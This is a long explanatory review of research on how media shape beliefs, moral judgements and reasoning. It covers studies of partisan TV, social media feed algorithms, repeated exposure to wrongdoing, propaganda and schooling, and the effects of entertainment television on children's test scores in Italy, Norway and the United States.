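The result may also not apply to other viewers or other times. Everyone in the sample had agreed to watch CNN if asked, and viewers who refused might have been harder to persuade. The month fell during a presidential campaign and a pandemic, when the two channels' coverage differed more than usual.

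### How coverage filtering works

In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute their results to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel decides whether to report information partly by whether it helps the channel's side. During the experiment, CNN gave much more time to the pandemic and the failures of the government's response, while Fox gave more to violent protests and the dangers of a Biden presidency. Participants who switched channels therefore heard about different events, as well as different opinions about the same events.

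News channels can give viewers very different pictures of a government just by choosing which true stories to report. Suppose a government has 20 successes and 20 failures in a year. Channel A reports 18 of the successes and 4 of the failures, while Channel B reports 4 of the successes and 18 of the failures.

| | Successes reported | Failures reported | Successes as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
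| What happened | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Channel A | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Channel B | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| Both channels | 22 | 22 | 50% |

A viewer who judges the government by what she has seen will think it very successful if she watches A and a disaster if she watches B. She could correct for this if she knew how each channel chose its stories, but people in laboratory experiments often fail to account for what a source leaves out. Watching both channels would give her an accurate picture here only because they happen to slant their selection equally in opposite directions.

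The CNN experiment does not show that a month of watching CNN made participants' overall picture of the world more accurate. They learned some things that Fox had not reported, but they may also have missed things that CNN left out. Broockman and Kalla chose Fox viewers because Trump was president and they expected Fox to omit bad news about his performance. Had a Democrat been in office, they would have asked CNN viewers to watch Fox.

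Participants who switched became more aware of the filter and were more likely to agree that Fox would not report it if Trump did something wrong. But most of them returned to the channel. Broockman told Poynter (2022), a journalism institute, that partisan media has power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

Slanted news can also mislead people who have heard the evidence it leaves out. For *Driving a Wedge Between Evidence and Beliefs* (2016), Garrett, Weeks and Neo surveyed 1,004 Americans up to three times during the 2012 presidential campaign. The survey covered four false or unsupported claims, two that suited Republicans and two that suited Democrats. One was that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. For each claim, the researchers asked respondents what the relevant experts or investigators had concluded and, separately, what they themselves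 believed.

People who used slanted websites were more likely to hold false beliefs that fit those sites' slant, but they were no less aware of the evidence against those beliefs. Some could correctly report what experts had concluded and still believed the opposite. Garrett and colleagues suggest that slanted sites lead people to reject conclusions they know experts have reached by attacking the other side's honesty and showing readers what people like them are supposed to think.

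Selective exposure may account for some of this link. Following the same people over several months reduces this problem but does not remove it. The findings may also differ from the CNN experiment's because most internet users at the time visited a wide range of sites and so came across the evidence somewhere, whereas Broockman and Kalla recruited people who watched a great deal of Fox and almost no CNN. Coverage filtering probably does the most harm to people who use few news sources.

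### Changing what people can easily reach

An experiment can get people to watch a news source by paying them by the hour. Other experiments have only made a source easier to reach and let participants choose whether to use it.

*The consequences of online partisan media* (Guess, Barberá and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,037 Americans during the 2018 congressional elections. The researchers paid some participants to make either Fox News or HuffPost, a left-leaning site, their browser's home page and to follow the site on social media. Browsing records showed that the change in diet lasted at least eight weeks. The researchers found little sign of any effect on political opinions or feelings about the parties. But both sites lowered trust in mainstream media, and the drop was still there up to a year later. In an earlier experiment, reading a single false article did not change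 respondents' trust in the media, so it may take longer exposure to lower trust.

A weaker intervention had even less effect in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave a random selection of university students in Beijing a free tool to bypass the blocks, and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those who received the tool never used it, and hardly any used it to read foreign news.

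For a limited time, some students could also win prizes in quizzes whose answers were in the foreign press. These students began to read it and kept reading after the quizzes ended. They learned more about events the censors had hidden, trusted the Chinese government less and became more pessimistic about the country's economy. Most students had apparently not known that the foreign press was worth their time, and a few months of reading it was enough to show them.

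The students in Beijing kept following their new news sources, while the American Fox viewers did not. The Chinese experiment lasted much longer, and foreign newspapers offered facts that no permitted source carried. The Fox viewers already knew of CNN and had chosen not to watch it.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Most social media platforms now use an algorithm to pick and order the posts each user sees, instead of showing posts in chronological order. The selection includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. If such algorithms push people toward one side, turning the algorithms off should change people's views.

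During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change (summarised in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). In another part of the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

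These studies were large, so the lack of an effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But everyone in them had used an algorithmic feed for years beforehand. If the algorithm had already changed their views, a few months without it might not change them back.

X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues designed their experiment to test the effects of switching in either direction. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users, some from each feed, randomly assigned them to one feed or the other, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

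| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

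Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had almost no effect, although that comparison included about three times as many people. On the three political questions, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along.

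The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed people who switched it on more posts by conservative activists, and some of them followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees much of what it led them to follow.

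This account has some weak points. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and better educated than the rest, and followed the news more closely. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who go out of their way to avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways that nobody measured. The effect seemed to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The experiment tested only one platform's algorithm, in one year. The questions were mostly about priorities and opinions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether users came to hold more false beliefs.

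Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility to the other side. Hostility can change, however, if researchers target the posts that provoke it. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hatred of the other party, or contempt for democracy, up or down in people's X feeds. Ten days of this mild treatment shifted feelings toward the other party slightly, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

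### Why do the results differ?

The effect of slanted news depends partly on how much of a person's diet changes. Broockman and Kalla's participants replaced several hours of television a week. The X algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in a feed from 14.6% to 17.1%, or about two or three extra posts in every hundred. Users could easily miss a change that small, so the effect on their opinions is somewhat surprising. But the algorithm also reduced posts from news organisations from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, and showed more posts from activists and entertainers. We can't tell from the experiment whether opinions changed because users saw more conservative posts or because they saw less news.

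How long an effect lasts seems to depend on how long the diet continues. The Fox viewers' beliefs drifted back when they returned to watching Fox. Fox's effect on votes did not fade between 2000 and 2004, but the channel was on the air the whole time. The students in Beijing kept up their new reading and kept their new beliefs. None of these studies is evidence that a few weeks of slanted news permanently change the beliefs of someone who then returns to a better source.

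How people react to a source also depends on what they already read. They can learn most from one that reports things they have not heard, so heavy Fox viewers could learn from CNN, and students in Beijing could learn even more from the foreign press. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, where viewers had other sources of news. The Facebook users whose feeds lost some like-minded content had presumably seen the same views many times before.

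Narrow news diets are common enough to matter. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) measured viewing with three new data sets because people report their own viewing inaccurately. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a guide to political science data, about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Few people who watch a channel on their own side also watch one on the other side. But over half of the audience are weak partisans, independents or supporters of the other party, who may be easier to persuade than the loyalists in the CNN experiment. Broockman and Kalla argue that many people start watching for reasons unrelated to politics and then form a habit.

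Experiments that make everyone watch the same thing may overstate how much political news changes attitudes when people choose what to watch. In some studies that let participants pick their own programme, the effect disappeared because the people who would have been open to persuasion were watching something else.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Seven weeks on X changed users' views of a current war and criminal case but not their party loyalty, which forms over many years. The 2018 experiment with browser home pages affected trust but not opinions. Most of the Meta studies measured attitudes and polarisation, so their null results do not rule out changes in what users believed about particular events.

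The effect of removing a source from someone's information diet depends on what replaces it. When Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, they became less polarised on political issues but also knew less about the news. Many had spent the time offline or watching television alone. A similar experiment before the 2020 election seemed to reduce votes for Trump slightly, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. A chronological feed, by contrast, keeps people on the platform and replaces the removed posts with others from accounts they already follow.

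## Does what people watch and read change their moral views?

Reading about the same wrongdoing several times makes it seem slightly less wrong, usually by one to five points on a 100-point scale. Years of schooling or broadcasting can change moral views much more, and people who grew up under the Nazis still showed the effects in surveys half a century after the war. But many studies of moral change measure what people say or do, which may differ from what they value.

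Suppose a television drama in the invented town portrays farmers who dump waste in the river as villains. A farmer who watches it may come to think that dumping is wrong, which is a change in values. He may keep his own opinion but decide that his neighbours disapprove, which is a change in perceived norms. He may stop dumping, which is a change in behaviour and could result from a new value, a new perceived norm or fear of a fine. Or he may keep dumping and still see nothing wrong with it, but stop admitting this to interviewers. A survey question such as "Is dumping wrong?" would not distinguish this last farmer from one whose values had changed.

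### Repeated wrongdoing seems less wrong

The moral repetition effect is the tendency to judge a bad act less harshly after repeatedly reading the same description of it. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, reports seven experiments with 3,301 people of 55 nationalities. Participants read about corporate misconduct, everyday wrongs and other offences, and rated the acts they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment.

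In the early experiments, people read the descriptions one after another and judged them a few minutes later, but real scandals reach people over days, between other messages and while they are doing other things. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, therefore sent five headlines a day to the phones of 607 American adults for 15 days. Participants rated how interesting each headline was. Eight of the headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, and each of these arrived 1, 3, 7 or 15 times. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the conduct was in these eight headlines and eight new ones, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely).

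People rated the repeated wrongdoings 79.4 on average and the new ones 80.9. Dividing the average difference by how much it varied from person to person gives a standardised effect (dz) of 0.12, about half the size found in laboratory experiments with similar headlines. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 judged the repeated wrongdoings more leniently and 45 judged them more harshly.

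As with truth ratings, each further repetition added less than the one before. The curve that Pillai and colleagues fitted is

rating = 80.8 − 0.80 × ln(number of times seen),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the count includes the final reading. Every doubling takes off another 0.55 points, so a headline seen 16 times loses about 2.2. If the same curve held far beyond the data, even a thousand readings would take off only 5.5 points. Repetition alone would not bring anyone to approve of slapping a baby.

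People also become more lenient about spreading false stories they have seen before. Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, showed participants six fake political headlines, then asked how unethical it would be to publish or share these and six new ones. In the first three experiments, they told participants just before the ratings that fact-checkers had found every headline false. Participants still judged the familiar ones less harshly. In the first experiment, repetition made no detectable difference to how accurate the headlines seemed, so greater belief cannot easily explain the result.

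The table compares these experiments with two from the supplement to *Affective and Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, in which each repetition came from a different source. All ratings are on the 100-point scale, where higher means more unethical.

| What participants judged | Participants | Earlier exposures | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a headline labelled false (Effron and Raj) | 138 | 4 | 70.4 | 66.4 |
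| Publishing a headline labelled false (Effron and Raj) | 796 | 1 | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| Sharing a fake headline with no label (Effron and Raj) | 296 | 4 | 57.4 | 52.8 |
| Corporate wrongdoing, texted over 15 days (Pillai and colleagues) | 607 | 1 to 15 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Corporate wrongdoing, from different news outlets | 1,003 | 2 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| Corporate wrongdoing, from different social media users | 807 | 2 | 75.7 | 72.6 |

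These are small shifts in ratings, and most of the experiments did not test whether people would act differently. Effron and Raj tried to test this once, at the end of the experiment without labels, by asking participants to choose four of the twelve headlines to show to people in a later study. On average, participants chose 2.25 headlines they had seen repeatedly and 1.75 new ones. But they also found the repeated headlines more accurate and more likeable, so they may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to morality.

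People might also give lenient ratings in private that they would not want others to see. In the experiment with social media users, the researchers asked half the participants to imagine that their ratings would appear online for friends and colleagues to read. Repetition lowered the ratings by 3.9 points in this group and by 2.3 points among people who expected confidentiality, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect persisted when people imagined an audience, although this is a mild form of pressure.

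### A weaker emotional response

The best-supported explanation is that people get used to bad news. A cruel act makes them less angry the fifth time they read about it than the first, and they judge it partly by how angry they feel. In the text-message experiment, repetition lowered anger by about two points, and the people who felt less angry also judged less harshly. In a statistical model, reduced anger accounted for about one point of the estimated 1.4-point fall in how harshly people judged. The model cannot prove that the change in anger came first, since people might feel less angry because they have decided that an act is not so bad.

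Experiments that change how people make the judgement are better evidence. When Effron told participants to judge by reason and set emotion aside, the moral repetition effect disappeared. Effron and Raj had earlier found a less clear result when they asked some of 761 participants to go with their first instinct and others to type two reasons before each rating. Repetition lowered the ratings by 2.8 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It became significant only after they excluded answers about headlines that participants believed were true.

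Effron and Raj had suggested a different cause for the result with fake headlines. A familiar headline may feel true even to someone who knows it is false, and spreading something that feels true may seem less bad. They did not test this directly. In the text-message experiment, the same headlines came to seem both truer (51 against 47 out of 100) and less unethical, although one might expect greater belief to make people harsher, since a real assault on a baby is worse than an invented one. Perhaps people look for excuses for acts they believe happened, but the data are too weak to tell.

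Repetition can also make wrongdoing seem common, and people tend to excuse what is common. Pillai and colleagues found some evidence of this, while Effron's earlier results were mixed. In a real scandal, though, people hear of the act from many sources and may conclude that it has become notorious, which should make them judge it more harshly.

*Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) tested these opposing influences in five experiments with 3,939 people. When participants saw the same misconduct reported by three outlets or individuals, the repetition dulled their feelings, and this generally outweighed the opposing influence, making them more lenient. When the researchers also displayed more than a million negative reactions to each familiar story, repetition still dulled participants' feelings but no longer softened their judgements. Repeated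 news of a scandal may therefore do little to make people more lenient if they also see how many others condemn it.

### Repeated opinions

People may also find an opinion more convincing because they have encountered it before. The usual source is a 1989 paper by Arkes and colleagues, but its test of this effect fell just short of statistical significance. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2023) ran three experiments with 552 people. They used general opinions, such as that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s, and political ones, such as that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents to violent crime.

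The effect of repetition depended on what people did when they first read the statements. In one experiment, they sorted the statements by topic, such as sports or history. They then rated repeated political opinions as more truthful than new ones (4.83 against 4.71 on a seven-point scale, a standardised effect of 0.15). Repetition raised ratings of general opinions by the same amount. In another experiment, people first decided whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, and repetition then made no measurable difference to their ratings of political opinions (4.18 against 4.14).

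General opinions that people had correctly identified as opinions even seemed less true when repeated. That reversal may have arisen because the researchers left out repeated opinions that a participant had mistaken for facts, which were probably the more believable ones, but kept all the new opinions. This choice does not affect the simpler finding that repetition does not make a statement seem truer when people notice it is an opinion. However, that finding relies on comparing separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to one sorting task or the other.

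A higher rating for "the death penalty deters crime" may not reflect a change in values. The statement is largely a claim about what the death penalty does, and a person could believe it while still thinking executions are wrong. *True and Moral by Repetition*, a study of stereotypes, comes closer to examining value judgements. Oğuz Taşbaş and Unkelbach found that repetition made people more willing to believe good things about invented groups, such as that "Tikus" are friendly. Such beliefs are probably easier to change than people's beliefs about their neighbours, because people have no experience of an invented group to check what they read against.

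### Schooling under the Nazis and in China

Governments have controlled what children learn for years at a time, much longer than the hour of a laboratory experiment or the two weeks of the text messages. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of Nazi teaching in people who had since lived for decades in a democracy. They used the German social survey of 1996 and 2006, which included questions about Jews. One question, quoted in *Taught to hate*, their summary of the work, was whether Jews try to profit from their status as victims.

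Germans who grew up under the Nazi regime were much more anti-Semitic than those born before or after them. Old age alone can't explain this, because the people born before them were older still but less anti-Semitic. Voigtländer and Voth found that average opinions of Jews were also much more negative among people born in the 1920s and 1930s, so the difference wasn't due to a few fanatics.

The increase was greatest in districts where voters had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Children there probably heard the same message at school and at home, whereas elsewhere a parent might have contradicted the teacher. Voigtländer and Voth concluded from these patterns that schools had probably had more influence than radio or cinema. Their evidence is indirect, because the same children also belonged to Nazi youth organisations and lived through the war.

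A survey taken half a century later also measures what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Germans who went to school after the war learned that open anti-Semitism was unacceptable, and some may have hidden their views, so the real difference between the generations could be smaller than the measured one. It is unlikely to be zero, because all the respondents lived in the same country and under the same public taboo when they answered.

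A textbook reform in China allowed a closer comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, provinces introduced a new politics curriculum for senior high schools. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Students who had started high school just before their province's change had studied the old books, while those who started a year later had studied the new ones. Because provinces switched in different years, the researchers could separate the effect of the books from that of being a year younger.

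Government documents set out the aims of the new textbooks, so the researchers could compare the results with them. Students who had used the new books had a more favourable view of how China is governed, held different views of democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The reform did not achieve every aim, and the evidence that it changed behaviour was mixed. Students may partly have learned which answers the authorities approve of. They were also an elite group, chosen by an exam that rewards mastery of the textbook, so other teenagers may have absorbed less.

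Both school studies cover subjects on which values and facts are hard to separate. A student who reads that markets cause crises may like markets less without any change in values. The German case does seem to involve a change in values, because hostility to Jews survived the defeat of the regime, the public exposure of its crimes and decades of contrary teaching.

### Radio in Rwanda

Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged violence against the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked the signal to some villages but not to their neighbours, and Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this as a natural experiment. He compared each village's reception with the number of people there whom courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

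David Yanagizawa-Drott found that participation in the Rwandan genocide was higher where reception of the radio station RTLM was better. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station. Organised militias were also more violent in villages whose neighbours could hear the broadcasts, and he estimated that these spillovers caused more militia violence than broadcasts heard in the villages themselves.

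These figures measure behaviour, and people can join in killing without changing their minds about whether it is right. The broadcasts may have persuaded some listeners that murder was justified, and others that the authorities supported the killing and would not punish it, or that refusing was dangerous. They also helped attackers know what others were doing. The killing spread into villages with poor reception, which suggests that some people responded to what their neighbours did rather than to anything they had heard on the radio.

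### Television drama and women's status in India

A change in moral views can also be welcome to most readers. Cable television reached many Indian villages around 2000, bringing popular serials about urban families in which women had more education and freedom than most rural viewers. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, as 21 of the villages gained cable. They compared changes in survey answers in those villages with changes in the rest.

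After cable television arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more say in household decisions. Attitudes in these villages had not been moving in this direction before they got cable, which makes it less likely that cable went to places that were already changing. But villages did not get cable at random, and some other change, such as better roads or higher incomes, could have arrived with it.

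Women might also have learned from television what educated people are supposed to say about wife-beating, and the study cannot rule this out for the attitude questions. But fertility also fell, and there were signs that more young children went to school. A woman can't change either of these just by giving an interviewer a more respectable answer. Some lives do seem to have changed, although births could have fallen because women came to want smaller families or because wives gained more power to insist on the family size they already wanted.

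The Indian serials and the Rwandan broadcasts had opposite moral effects, but they may have worked in similar ways. Both gave an audience a picture of how other people behave and what they accept, and whether the result is harmful depends on what that picture contains.

### A radio drama that changed norms more than beliefs

Few experiments have measured private beliefs and perceived norms separately. Paluck (2009) did so in a year-long experiment in Rwanda, reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*. She randomly assigned communities to listen to one of two radio soap operas. One was about two villages in conflict and carried messages about prejudice, violence and recovery from trauma, and the other was about health. People listened in groups, as many Rwandans did at the time.

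The reconciliation drama changed what listeners saw as normal or expected in their community, including intermarriage, trust and openly disagreeing with others, but did little to change their personal beliefs about prejudice and violence. It also changed their behaviour. At the end of the year, each listening group received a set of tapes and had to decide who would look after them. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand the tapes to a local leader, while the reconciliation groups argued more about the decision and chose more often to manage the tapes together.

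A drama can therefore change how people treat one another while leaving their convictions mostly unchanged. This is plausible where saying the wrong thing could be dangerous, because people have more reason to speak once they learn that others will tolerate dissent. The experiment covered only about a dozen communities, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results. People also discussed the programme in groups as they listened, and hearing a neighbour approve of a character may have mattered as much as the character did. Someone who watches alone might learn less about what other people accept.

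Paluck's result is a reason to be cautious about the studies that measured only one outcome. The drama would have looked like a failure if she had asked listeners only about their personal beliefs, and it might have seemed to change their values if she had recorded only their behaviour.

### Heavy viewers and light viewers

Since the late 1960s, communication researchers have taken another approach to studying long-term viewing, typically using surveys to compare people's viewing hours with their beliefs. George Gerbner proposed that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it, a process he called cultivation. For example, television shows far more violence than most people encounter, so heavy viewers should think crime is more common and strangers are less trustworthy than light viewers do.

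*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) pooled five decades of these studies, with more than 400 separate samples. The average correlation was about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that about 1% of the variation in people's answers goes along with differences in viewing.

Pooling so many samples gives a precise estimate of the correlation, but surveys of this kind cannot show what causes it. Frightened people may stay at home and watch more television, for example, and combining four hundred surveys does not rule this out, because they all share the same weakness.

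The correlation may also miss part of television's influence. If everyone in a country grows up with the same programmes, and light viewers pick up the same ideas from friends who watch more, light and heavy viewers will give similar answers even if television has changed them all. Jensen and Oster avoided this problem by studying villages as cable arrived, when some people had it and others did not. Cultivation studies also combine different kinds of outcome, such as estimates of the crime rate (a factual belief) and distrust of strangers (an attitude), neither of which is a moral judgement.

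## Can a poor diet weaken the ability to reason?

Light entertainment television lowered children's later test scores in Italy and Norway, although early television in the United States did no measurable harm. The lasting losses were small in the largest datasets. Evidence on short online videos is much weaker, and no study here shows that any kind of media permanently damages an adult's reasoning.

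The popular name for this worry is "brain rot". Oxford University Press made it the word of the year for 2024, and computer scientists have since applied it to language models trained on junk text. The phrase covers three different claims. Suppose a boy in the invented town spends two hours a day watching clips about the mayor's hat. He may learn less because he would otherwise have been reading (crowding out). He may get so used to a new clip every few seconds that he can't concentrate on a page of text (loss of attention). Or he may reason less well at 30 than he otherwise would have, even if he gave up the clips years before (loss of lasting ability).

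Natural experiments with television provide causal evidence that childhood viewing can lower school results and slightly reduce adult cognitive ability. The most likely reason is that television takes time away from other activities, though the evidence for this is less direct. In a randomised trial, people concentrated better after two weeks without internet on their phones, but this does not show that short videos weaken concentration or that any loss lasts.

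### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

In the early 1980s Silvio Berlusconi combined many local Italian stations into a television network, later called Mediaset. It reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. Light entertainment and films filled 90% of its airtime, and it had no news programmes until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to educational programmes.

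Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used the years when only some towns could receive Mediaset. They could not simply compare towns with and without it, because the transmitters tended to stand in richer, more urban areas. In the 2018 working version, they used the position, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters to calculate two signal strengths for each town: the actual signal, which hills weaken, and the signal the town would have received if the land had been flat.

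If two towns would get the same signal over flat land, any difference in their actual signals comes from the hills between them and the transmitters. The researchers compared towns within small areas and adjusted for altitude and rough terrain. Stronger signals were not associated with any particular voting pattern between 1976 and 1992, but they were associated with slightly higher income and education, which the researchers also adjusted for. Any advantage they didn't adjust for would probably have raised test scores, so it can't easily explain why scores fell.

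Since everyone had Mediaset by 1990, the study measures the effect of getting it earlier. By then, towns that got it before 1985 had received it for about seven years, and the rest for about four. The table shows how adults' results changed with each standard deviation increase in 1985 signal strength. The test scores come from a 2012 survey of adult skills, where the average score was about 255. The civic answers come from election surveys between 1994 and 2013.

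| Age in 1985 | Numeracy score | Literacy score | Interested in politics | Member of an association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | −16.8 | −12.6 | −15 points | −11 points |
| 10 to 24 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +1 point | +1 point |
| 25 to 44 | −2.2 | −1.9 | +2 points | −4 points |

Only people who were young children in 1985 did clearly worse. Their numeracy fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation and their literacy by about a fifth. But the skills survey had 4,598 participants of all ages, so these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for numeracy is a loss of 2 to 32 points, and the interval for literacy includes zero.

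Army records are a better guide to the size of the effect, because they cover 1.36 million men who were between 7 and 12 in 1985. At about 18, the men took a test that scored their intelligence from 1 to 7. One standard deviation more signal lowered the average score of 5.09 by only 0.02 to 0.05 points. The loss was more noticeable among the weakest scorers, where the share who scored too low to serve rose from 2.4% by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The test is an imperfect measure of reasoning because it drew partly on a personality questionnaire.

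### From entertainment to populist votes

Places with a stronger early signal also voted more for Forza Italia, the party Berlusconi founded shortly before the 1994 election. Its vote share was 0.85 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of signal, and a similar gap remained through five elections, up to 2008. By 2013 the gap had nearly gone, but the same places gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new party with a different ideology. Both parties were populist, meaning they claimed to speak for ordinary people against a self-serving political class.

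The effect came from the youngest and oldest viewers. Early access to Mediaset raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or over. The older group had become attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi, so slanted news may explain their votes.

For the younger group, Durante and colleagues suggest that weaker skills and less interest in public life made a simple message more appealing. Forza Italia's manifestos were easier to read than other parties', and Berlusconi used a larger share of common words in television debates. The parties that gained most from early access to Mediaset also did worst in towns with more educated voters.

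This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The ability tests and the votes come from different people, so the researchers could not check whether those whose skills suffered were the ones who turned to populists. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, argue instead that the programmes had a lasting cultural influence through the values and worldviews they presented. Early viewers were no more likely than others to oppose abortion or equal rights for same-sex couples, which counts against a general shift to traditional conservatism. But entertainment could have passed on other values that the surveys did not cover, and a child could absorb those without becoming worse at reasoning.

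### Cable in Norway and early television in America

Norway had a single television channel until 1981, run by the state with an educational mission. The government then allowed cable companies to carry foreign satellite channels, which showed almost nothing but light entertainment. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) found that boys with more access to these channels later had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school.

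The companies laid cable where homes were close together, at different times in different municipalities. In the 2016 version of their paper, Hernæs and colleagues compared about 310,000 men born between 1974 and 1987 and adjusted for their parents' education and income. Families who wanted cable might have moved to get it, so the researchers used coverage in the municipality where each boy was born to predict how much access to cable he had.

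Each year of living in a municipality with full cable coverage lowered a young man's score on the army's ability test by 0.0053 standard deviations, or 0.08 IQ points. If the effect adds up evenly, 18 years of full coverage would lower his score by about 1.4 points. The average man in the study had the equivalent of 3.3 years, which would lower it by about a quarter of a point. The estimate is for living where cable was available, so the loss among boys who watched it was probably larger. The army had no ability scores for women, but girls' high school completion did not change.

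A similar comparison in the United States gave a different result. Television reached cities at different times in the 1940s and 1950s, and Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, compared the later test scores of children who had it for more or fewer years before school. Their best estimate was a gain of about 0.02 standard deviations for each extra year of television, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 per year.

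The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The American result rules out large harm, but it is easily compatible with a loss as small as the Norwegian one, 0.0053 standard deviations a year. The American study also covers only the years before school, while the Norwegian losses were largest for boys who had cable at elementary school age.

### What did viewing replace?

The most likely reason for the difference is that television replaced different activities. An hour of viewing helps or harms a child's learning depending on whether the child learns more or less from the programme than from the activity it replaced. Suppose two children in the invented town each start watching an hour of cartoons a day. Anna gives up an hour of reading and falls behind. Ben, whose family doesn't speak the language of his school, used to spend that hour alone with nothing to do, so he learns some useful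 words from the same cartoons.

Gentzkow and Shapiro reached this conclusion themselves because in their data television seemed to help disadvantaged children most, raising their reading and general knowledge scores. The Norwegian estimates fit the same explanation, since the losses seemed largest among boys from more educated families, who probably had more stimulating activities to give up. Reading among Norwegian boys and young men aged 16 to 24 fell from 39 minutes a day in 1980 to 10 in 2000, a steeper drop than among girls. But these are national trends, and reading might have declined without cable.

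The content of television also matters. The Norwegian channels competed with a state broadcaster that aimed to educate, and Mediaset showed far less news and educational programming than RAI. By contrast, children in the United States who could watch *Sesame Street*, which set out to teach letters and numbers, did better at school, according to research by Kearney and Levine, described by Hernæs and colleagues.

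*More Channels, Lower Scores* (Caria, Checchi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Italian study that has not yet been peer reviewed, tests the explanation in schools. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy switched off its analogue television signal one area at a time, and households needed a digital decoder to keep watching. The study found that children's entertainment across all channels combined grew from 12 hours a day in 2007 to 179 in 2013. Children's daily viewing of two of the new channels rose from about 5 minutes to nearly 30, but hardly any children watched the new educational channel.

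Two years after the switch, pupils' scores had fallen by 0.08 standard deviations in literacy and 0.12 in mathematics, compared with those of pupils in areas that had not yet switched. The share of families with a decoder had risen by about 40 percentage points. If the switch affected only the families that gained a decoder, their children's scores fell by 0.20 standard deviations in literacy (0.08 / 0.40) and 0.30 in mathematics (0.12 / 0.40). The loss was larger in primary school than in middle school.

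If watching television crowds out learning, it should do more harm to children who have free afternoons. In literacy, primary pupils who went to school only in the morning did lose more, 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.03 for those who stayed all day. In mathematics, the two groups lost about the same, 0.15 and 0.17. Even the literacy difference could be due to chance, because the study had few separate areas to compare. The viewing data cover only three channels, so the children may have switched to them from other programmes without watching more television overall.

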